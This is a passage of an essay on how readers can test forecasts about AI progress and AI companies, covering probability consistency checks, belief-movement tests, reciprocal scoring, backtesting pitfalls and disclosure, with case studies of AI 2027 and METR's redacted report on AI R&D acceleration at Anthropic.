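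Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to "Anthropic will be first" and 60% to "Anthropic will not be first". The trader moves these prices to about 45% and 55%. If Anthropic is first, the trader loses 11 cents on one price and gains 12 on the other. If it isn't, the trader gains 10 cents and loses 9. The guaranteed profit is 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues count anything from that size up as a violation. For an event with probability $a$ whose opposite has probability $b$, the general formula is

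$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

which is zero when $a+b=1$. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of nearly 6 cents, because errors near 0% and 100% cost more on a logarithmic scale.

Paleka and colleagues ran ten such checks on AI models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared the violations with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the less consistent models were also less accurate:

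| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news reports |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of A or B fits the chances of each | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| The chance of A and B fits the chances of each | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

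The check on conditional probabilities was the most useful. For example, someone who thinks Google has a 40% chance of releasing a new flagship model by June, and an 80% chance of leading if it does, should give a 32% chance to both happening. Asking about an event and its opposite was much less useful. On the news questions, the models that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate.

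These correlations are less impressive given that the same models' error rates on MMLU, the test made of exam questions, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Better models are both more consistent and more accurate, so part of the relationship probably comes from general ability. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random variation in a forecaster's answers, had higher correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small, though, and none of this shows that the same relationship holds among human commentators.

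Making forecasts consistent doesn't make them accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, until they contradicted each other less. The forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes several of the checks. In a race among five companies, giving each a 20% chance of winning is consistent, and so is giving xAI 96% and each of the others 1%.

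The arithmetic also applies to forecasts by several people. Suppose the heads of five rival companies each give their own company a 60% chance of finishing first. At most one company can do so, so the five probabilities should average no more than 20%. They are therefore at least 40 points too high on average, although nobody can yet tell whose forecast is furthest off.

### Ranges that can't all be right

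In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, mostly as ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini (2025) published the ranges before any of the answers were known. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best publicly available AI system would beat. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to contain the answer, but readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

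This test counts how many forecasters' ranges contain each possible outcome. The highest count is the largest number of people who can be right. If six people give 90% ranges of \$40 billion to \$60 billion for OpenAI's revenue next year, and four give \$70 billion to \$100 billion, at most six of the ten can be right, fewer than the nine expected if all were calibrated. The test also works for two forecasters. If both are calibrated, each misses on 10% of questions. At least one of them must miss whenever their 90% ranges don't overlap, so that should happen on at most 20% of questions.

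The result follows from logic alone, but it applies to the group, not to any one member. For example, half of Carlini's readers may have been right about the programming contest. Overconfidence also isn't universal among people who follow AI, since the 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey contained the outcome 77% of the time.

A reader can also check a forecast range against what is already true. Some of Carlini's respondents thought that even in the best case AI would beat fewer than half of the contestants, although OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat at least half when they answered. Other respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between \$300 billion and \$500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range eight months after Carlini published the results.

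Bad forecasts pass the overlap test if everyone makes the same mistake. If all of AI Digest's respondents had put the AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 between \$10 billion and \$25 billion, they would have agreed and still missed the \$30.4 billion outcome. A single forecaster can also pass by giving a range too wide to be useful. One of Carlini's respondents, whom he praised, put the valuation between \$2 billion and \$20 trillion.

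### How much a forecast should move

Frequent revisions to a forecast can look like indecision or like close attention to the news. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much revision to expect from a rational forecaster. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero once the answer is known. A rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

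To see why, suppose a forecast moves from $p$ to $p'$. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

$$(p'-p)^2-\left[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\right]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

Someone who expects to say 60% next month should already say 60% today, so the expected change in a rational forecaster's probability is zero. The right-hand side therefore also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both will be heads:

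| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of $0.25 \times 0.75$.

Suppose a forecaster started from the January crowd's 13% chance that Anthropic would lead Arena in November, then followed the headlines. They said 80% when Anthropic led in March, 20% in the summer, 80% again in September and 0% when Google won. Their movement, the sum of the squared changes in probability, is 1.81, while a rational forecaster starting from 13% would average 0.11. Because movement can't be negative, a rational forecaster would reach 16 times that average at most one time in 16. This is good evidence of overreaction, but it isn't conclusive because it comes from only one question.

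That bound is cautious. For a forecast that starts at 50%, it implies that a rational forecaster's movement will exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this also holds for 2.69, and their calculations suggest that the true threshold is near 1.3. No similar test can show that someone moved too little on a single question, because a rational forecast can barely move. If Google leads and nothing happens for months, the probability that it will still lead in November may rise by a fraction of a point each day, and the squares of such small changes add up to almost nothing.

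Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the drop in their uncertainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

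The total movement in a person's forecasts is only indirectly connected with their accuracy. In Augenblick and Rabin's simple models, people who neglect base rates or overreact to news change their beliefs too much, and people who underreact change them too little. But *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A commentator who overreacts to every rumour and underreacts to a major release could therefore show the right total movement.

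An uninformed forecaster can also pass. Someone who keeps each of five companies at 20% all year, until the result is public, has an expected movement of $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$ for each company. This equals the initial uncertainty of $0.2 \times 0.8$, even though nobody learned anything from the forecasts before the result.

### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have had to defend revisions to their forecasts in public. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder slipped to 2029 during 2025, and Lifland's to about 2032. Kokotajlo attributed the change to better models of AI progress and slightly slower progress than expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028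 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

Revising dates both earlier and later is a good sign. If forecasters always moved their dates later, readers could predict the next revision, and the forecasters should have made it already. But a single change of direction doesn't establish a pattern.

Augenblick and Rabin's main test needs probabilities, so it doesn't apply to forecasts given as expected dates. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to tell whether a change is large. Dates have no such limits, and they prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster given the right kind of evidence. Testing expected dates therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, because for a rational forecaster the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance.

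If Kokotajlo's date had a standard deviation of four years, its variance would be 16. Moving the date a year and a half later and then a year and a half earlier gives a squared movement of $1.5^2+1.5^2=4.5$, which would be normal if the evidence had reduced the variance to 11.5, or a standard deviation of 3.4 years. If the initial standard deviation were only 18 months, the variance would be 2.25. The same two revisions would then already total twice the squared movement that a rational forecaster should average before the event arrives, though even that would be far from proof of a mistake.

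The real dates are harder to judge than these invented figures for three other reasons. The co-authors publish medians, while the theorem is about expected values. They also changed the milestone from a superhuman coder to an "Automated Coder", AI that a company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. Finally, dates move later as time passes without an arrival. If the monthly chance of arrival is constant, each such month moves the median one month later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about that chance.

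Some news reports made the revisions look larger than they were. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project objects that newspapers including the Guardian compared its old most likely date with a new median. The most likely year for an event can be well before the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened, because the event might also take decades. The team concedes it hadn't displayed the comparable figures prominently.

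The theorem implies that forecasters should become more certain on average. A reply to a reader's question on the AI Futures Project's blog said that uncertainty should fall in expectation "or else we're messing something up", but that it could still rise if progress looked slow, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. In the summer of 2026 the team moved its dates slightly earlier and, as one would hope, described itself as "somewhat more confident".

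Asking for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date would make the revisions testable. If Kokotajlo's probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 had gone from 50% to 35% and then to 55%, the sum of the squared changes would be $0.15^2+0.2^2=0.0625$. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, that sum should average 0.25 by the time the question settles, so those revisions would be unremarkable.

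### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions can never be settled, such as whether Anthropic would have led the index without Claude Code. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward careful forecasts on such questions. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how closely their forecast matches the other group's median. If that median is 40%, a forecast of 45% has a squared error of 0.0025 and one of 80% has a squared error of 0.16. Forecasts can be scored as soon as both groups have answered, rather than years later by a vote of experts.

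A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and unbiased should expect its median to be near the truth, so the best prediction of that median is the forecaster's own best estimate. But forecasters could also match each other without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They would win if they all answered zero, just as they would if they all did serious research and answered 500 million. If everybody knows that at least one of them always does the research, the others have to do it too to match that person's answer.

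In the first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored whole ranges of possible values, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

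This is encouraging, but the experiment tested an easier situation than the one the method is for. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the participants were predicting answers that were themselves tied to real outcomes. On a question without an answer, each group can only try to predict what the other group will say.

A second experiment came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen successful forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and just under 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The experiment therefore rewarded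 forecasters for being close to people who were also much too optimistic. The policy estimates might still be good, since they depend on differences between forecasts, but the teams' agreement is only weak evidence that they are.

Reciprocal scoring could easily favour the less accurate forecast about AI, too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI systems later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring with 2.3% as the target, a 50% forecast would have had a squared error of 0.23 and a 2.3% forecast would have had none. Scored against the outcome, the 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 and the 2.3% forecast has one of 0.95.

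Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private knowledge. An engineer who has seen an excellent unreleased model should ignore it when predicting the forecasts of a group that hasn't. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$. That may work for an obscure article, but not for a secret that a company guards. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the typical difference at only 15%.

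Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, takes a different approach and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an opinion and also estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 35% of researchers say that Anthropic has the best AI, when the average prediction was 25%, and 45% name Google, when the average prediction was 55%. Each Anthropic answer earns 0.34 and each Google answer loses 0.20.

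The scheme relies on the fact that holding an opinion is some evidence that others hold it too. Someone who sincerely prefers Anthropic's AI will usually think this view is more common than other people think it is, and so expects its actual share of answers to exceed the average prediction. Answering honestly is then the best strategy, provided there are many respondents who start from similar background beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

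The truth serum can reward honest answers that are wrong. If a misleading benchmark result convinces a surprising number of researchers that Anthropic is ahead, the method rewards all of them. It is therefore more useful for learning what researchers at competing companies really think than for predicting which company will win. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for long-range questions. Using either method alongside those scores is safer than using it to replace them.

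### Events that should change a forecast early

A forecaster can also name an earlier event that would change their mind and state how much it would do so. Suppose that in January somebody gave Anthropic a 13% chance of leading Arena in November and a 20% chance of leading on 8 April. They added that an April lead would raise the November figure to 40%. Their forecast if Anthropic wasn't leading in April, $x$, then follows from

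$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times x = 0.13$$

which gives $x = 6\%$. A forecaster who promises to go up to 40% on good news but to stay at 13% on bad news contradicts their own starting figure.

Anthropic did lead on 8 April, so this forecaster should have moved to 40%. Staying at 13% would mean ignoring evidence they had called important, and jumping to 80% would mean giving it far more weight than they had thought it deserved. A reader could have spotted either mistake seven months before the question closed.

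The calculation also shows how useful the April reading was likely to be. The expected squared change in the forecast is $0.2 \times 0.27^2 + 0.8 \times 0.0675^2 = 0.018$, which is 16% of the initial uncertainty of 0.113. Checking for a dramatic but improbable event is usually less useful. If an event has a 1% chance and would raise the forecast from 13% to 90%, the expected squared change is only 0.006, or about 5% of the initial uncertainty.

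The Forecasting Research Institute uses this idea to find good questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person which events before then would substantially change their estimate, and by how much. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events and the probabilities that follow from them. The team turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

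The questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The most informative question overall, due by 2050, was about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the forecasting sites. Most early indicators of distant outcomes therefore justify only small changes to a forecast.

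"Informative" here means that the eight superforecasters expected the events to change their minds, not that the events predict extinction. They made some of these difficult estimates in a minute or less. A forecaster with a bad theory can name an indicator, watch it happen and update exactly as promised, even if the indicator has nothing to do with the outcome. The 2022 tournament gives reason for caution, because accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would, but it will take much longer to establish whether the indicators were good ones.

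The method also takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions. One or two events and the probabilities attached to them would be enough for a forecast about next year's leading AI company.

### Testing AI forecasters on the past

Developers can test an AI model's forecasting by asking it about events that have already happened but came after its training data ends. This is called backtesting, and it gives a score in hours instead of months. It doesn't work on people, because they can't forget outcomes they already know. Backtesting has become common as companies build AI forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information from the future gets into the test.

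When a test includes only questions whose answers are already known, that selection can reveal the answers. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If that question appears in a 2025 test with a known answer, the answer must be no. Similarly, if a set contains only questions settled by December 2026 and one asks whether xAI will lead Arena at any time before 2030, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and others had settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in one by Tao and others were trivial for the same reason.

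Even a small leak of answers into a test matters because good forecasters' scores are close together. If a system has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions whose answers it doesn't know, already knowing the answers to a tenth of the test improves its overall score to 0.18. In MacKay's example, a forecaster whose probabilities were always ten percentage points off scored only 0.01 worse than one whose probabilities were exactly right.

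Writing questions from old news reports creates another problem, because newspapers report what happened and mostly ignore what didn't. One generated question asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anybody would think to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On yes-or-no questions from the same benchmark, simple programs that looked for such hints were right more than 80% of the time.

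Searching the web makes leaks harder to prevent. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to the months before October 2024 and found a page dated January that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Correctly dated pages can also leak information, because today's search engine determines which of them appear. A search for "Wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A backtest of the January question about Arena could go wrong in the same way if the search engine ranked old articles about Google's models higher because of what those models did later.

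A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff. GPT-4o denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, after its stated cutoff, but gave the correct date when the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. They acknowledge that it might have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. Leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff reduces the risk that the model already knows the outcome, and using only questions about events after the model's release nearly eliminates it.

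A system can also do well in a backtest without any leak. Many test questions come from forecasting sites, so the system may have read the human forecasts it is supposed to match and copied them. Or it can base many answers on one assumption that happens to be right. If 40 questions depend on which company leads in AI, a system that assumes Anthropic will lead and answers accordingly will score very well or very badly across all 40 because of a single guess.

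The evidence on consistency checks also depends on backtests. The 2025 paper criticises questions made from news reports, including those in the 2024 study, which shares its lead author. The 2024 study also used 242 questions from forecasting sites. Although this is a small sample, its correlations deserve more trust than those from the news-report questions, because the researchers kept only questions that were due to settle, and did settle, between May and August 2024.

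## What a forecaster has to disclose

Most tests that can be applied before the outcome is known only work on what the forecaster has published. For example, readers can't check FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic for contradictory probabilities, because it doesn't give any. The table lists nine things a reader needs, what goes wrong without each, and how much of each FutureSearch's January article supplies.

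| Item | What a reader can't do without it | FutureSearch's January article |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Score the forecast, or weigh it against the cost of being wrong | None |
| Resolution criteria | Establish whether the forecast came true | A date and five companies, but no measure |
| Data, with their date | Notice that the forecast is stale, or that two forecasters used the same evidence | The models compared, but few sources |
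| Method | Repeat the calculation | Ranks and averages |
| Weights and assumptions | Find the judgement they disagree with | Which factors count more, but not how much more |
| Sensitivity | Tell which news should change the forecast | A remark that xAI's new funding could change it |
| Earlier forecasts | Judge the forecaster's record | "Since mid-2024", with no list |
| Revisions | Tell an update from a quiet replacement | None yet |
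| Interests | Allow for a motive | The author's past work at Google and on *AI 2027*, but nothing about shareholdings |

Even a reader who trusts the forecasters needs to know what evidence they used. Suppose two forecasters started at 50% and each now puts Anthropic's chances at 70%. If they relied on separate evidence, the reader should combine it and estimate 84%. If both relied on the same leaked test result, the reader should estimate 70%. The reader can't choose between these figures without knowing what each forecaster read.

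FutureSearch has set a good example on revisions with a note on *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), which says the company is preserving the text as a record of what it predicted. The article names its four forecasters and discloses that they disagreed with one another and with their co-authors. But it describes the chance of superhuman coders arriving soon only as a "significant probability", and expects what follows to come "much later" than in the scenario. Readers have to find the numbers in the separate forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027*.

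### The weight FutureSearch left out

FutureSearch published enough of its method for a reader to work out some of what is missing. Google led on average rank, by 2.0 to Anthropic's 2.6, until the author gave talent and research automation more weight. Suppose each of those two factors counts $w$ times as much as model quality, data or computing power. Anthropic's ranks then add up to $1+5+5+w+w = 11+2w$, and Google's to $2+1+1+3w+3w = 4+6w$. Lower is better, so Anthropic is ahead when

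$$11+2w < 4+6w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 1.75$$

At that weight, talent and automation make up 54% of the total, compared with 40% when all five factors count equally. These are the weighted averages for the top three companies:

| Weight on talent and on automation | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 1.75 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
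| 5 | 1.62 | 2.62 | 2.31 |

FutureSearch gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place", and in this scheme they tie when the weight is exactly 3. So 3 is a reasonable guess at the weight the author had in mind, although the author may never have chosen a number. With that weight, talent and automation would make up two thirds of the score.

Giving less weight to data and computing power can produce the same result. FutureSearch takes Anthropic's good models as "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think", since Anthropic has the least data of the five. It also predicts that a shortage of computing power won't slow Anthropic much. If data and computing power each count half as much as model quality, Anthropic overtakes Google at any $w$ above 0.75, so talent and automation need no extra weight. A reader who thinks talent is overrated could still accept the pick,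 but can't tell from the article which adjustment led to it.

Averaging ranks also hides the size of the gaps. FutureSearch called the top three companies "effectively tied" on model quality and then ranked them first, second and third. If all three instead share the average rank of 2, Anthropic's plain average worsens to 2.8 and OpenAI's improves to 2.6, so Anthropic drops to third. Anthropic then needs a weight above 2 to pass Google.

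The list of rivals affects the result even more. Anthropic ranks fifth of five in both data and computing power. Without xAI and Meta, which FutureSearch didn't expect to win, it ranks third in both. Anthropic then has the best unweighted average rank, at 1.8, ahead of Google at 2.0 and OpenAI at 2.2. Removing two companies that weren't expected to win changes which company comes first, so the method doesn't measure the gap between the leading companies very well.

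The five factors also overlap, because talented researchers and plentiful computing power help make models good. Converting an average of ranks into a probability requires a further step.

The pick may still be right, but this suggests that the table had little to do with it and that the author's real reason was the belief that research automation will decide the race. A more useful disclosure would have given one probability if that belief is true and another if it is false, for example 45% and 25%. The reader could then concentrate on whether the belief is true, which is the question that matters most.

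### What published code made possible

*AI 2027* disclosed far more than FutureSearch did in January, including the code of the simulation that produced its dates. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined that code, which was only about 300 lines long, in detail. Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, wrote the critique in their spare time.

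Much of the critique concerned one assumption. The model allowed for the possibility that the growth of time horizons would accelerate, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, and $n$ doublings take

$$50\,(1-0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

Ten doublings take 33 months on this curve, compared with 50 at a constant pace. Twenty doublings take only 44 months, and no number of them takes more than 50. Ten doublings are a factor of about 1,000, so if AI had been a thousand times worse at the start, this curve would have put the superhuman coder only 11 months later. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve and very little on how good AI is now. An outsider could establish this only because the team had published the formula.

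The team responded well to titotal's critique. Lifland checked it for errors before it was published, then released an updated model that, in titotal's view, resolved some of the objections but not most of them. The team defended the original as the least bad model available and argued that publishing even a flawed model lets others criticise and build on it. The team has since moved to a new model.

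*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal's critique demanded too close a match with past data in several places, and objects to the word "bad" in the critique's title. The point about past data is partly right, since nobody has data on an event that has never happened. But it doesn't justify the accelerating curve, where the problem is how little the starting point matters.

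Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the faults in it. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a reader who had already run the simulation and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious. That reader still missed many of the problems titotal found, but the change produced a version of the forecast the reader could believe. Nobody can adjust FutureSearch's pick in the same way without guessing the weights.

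The *AI 2027* team also shared a graph of how it expected time horizons to grow, but drew the curve incorrectly, so it didn't match the team's own model. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario in February 2026, it reported that time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph but 1.04 times the pace of the intended model. At those paces, the scenario's 23 months to a superhuman coder would become 35 months (March 2028) and 22 months (February 2027), respectively. Someone who had only the graph would have thought AI progress was running a year late, when it was slightly ahead of the team's intended forecast.

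The correction favours the team, which is a reason to check it. The team took the intended curve from a central run among those in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and had some freedom in choosing that run. The code is public, so a sceptic can choose another run and see how much the figure of 1.04 changes.

### Standards from intelligence, epidemics and medicine

American intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since 2007, last revised in 2023 according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an earlier version as *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. It tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, assess alternative explanations and state how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They should also explain what follows if an assumption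 proves wrong and, where appropriate, name the developments that would change their minds.

The directive defines words for probability as numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They differ, since someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads.

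Words with defined probability ranges give readers much of the information that numbers would. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, a reader who assumes the midpoint, 67.5%, is at most 12.5 percentage points away from what the analyst believes, which worsens the expected Brier score by no more than 0.016. But a company that needs a 75% chance before it signs a contract can't tell whether "likely" is enough.

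ICD 203 doesn't require resolution criteria or a scored record, so an agency can comply fully without anyone learning how often it is right. Evidence that compliant reports are more accurate is also hard to find. ODNI has a scale for rating reports against the standards, and *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) examines whether that scale is reliable or valid and how to combine its ratings into an overall score. Even a perfect scale would measure only compliance, because a report can describe its sources impeccably and still reach the wrong conclusion.

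The EPIFORGE guidelines, a 19-item checklist that specialists in epidemic forecasting agreed on in 2020, come closer to what forecasts about AI companies need. They ask researchers to define what they are forecasting and how far ahead, and to state whether they made the forecast in real time or after the event. They also ask researchers to publish their data and code or explain why they can't, describe how they measure accuracy, and compare their results with a simple benchmark model where possible. The checklist is based on expert agreement, which doesn't show that using it makes forecasts better.

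The evidence is stronger for preregistration, in which researchers file their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit. After that year, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things also changed, including the quality of the standard care that new drugs had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is large, and we would expect one if researchers had earlier been choosing the outcome that looked best.

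Someone who writes resolution criteria in advance is doing much the same thing, though it does nothing to improve the reasoning behind the forecast.

### Evidence that only the company can see

AI companies hold most of the evidence about research automation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

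The evidence that outsiders can examine is rather weak. In METR's main analysis, a composite of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of 1.9. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public numbers alone are therefore compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling. METR's verdict also rests on evidence that it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

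METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than silent editing, but readers still have only a verdict, and METR's reliability limits how much they can learn from it, however strong the hidden evidence is. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. The report then has a Bayes factor of 4, which raises a reader's probability of a doubling from 50% to 80%. If the hidden evidence has a Bayes factor of 100, a reader who could see it and judge it would go from 50% to 99%.

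There is some reason to consider METR fairly reliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's reviews are more informative because it sometimes contradicts the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the team apparently changed its mind because of what it saw.

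Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, because Anthropic had the most reason to hide whatever works best. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were quite unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic's August report shows how much a company's public summary can leave out. In public, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. If an estimate of 1.97 typically misses by about 0.3 in either direction, the chance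 that the true value is above 2 is 46%, which "not yet" describes poorly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A number published without its method can also mislead readers. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If Anthropic had published only the 12, many readers would have mistaken it for the speed at which Claude was improving and been off by a factor of six.

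Even the complete report would be limited evidence of which company will lead, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past and not with Google or OpenAI. If AI has doubled the pace at all three companies, the finding has a Bayes factor of about 1 for the claim that Anthropic will come first.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's redacted report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't prevent Anthropic from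 showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument in that exchange, since Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors and a committee isn't a competitor. Leaks are the obvious risk. A confidential copy would also help the public only indirectly, by adding a second group whose verdict outsiders have to trust.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published a few weeks before METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and methods as well as their verdicts. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust them on difficult scientific judgements. Publishing the evidence and methods lets other scientists tell which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for companies to get away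 with hiring friendly ones. METR's assessment falls well short of that standard, more because of Anthropic's choice than METR's.

### Sealed forecasts

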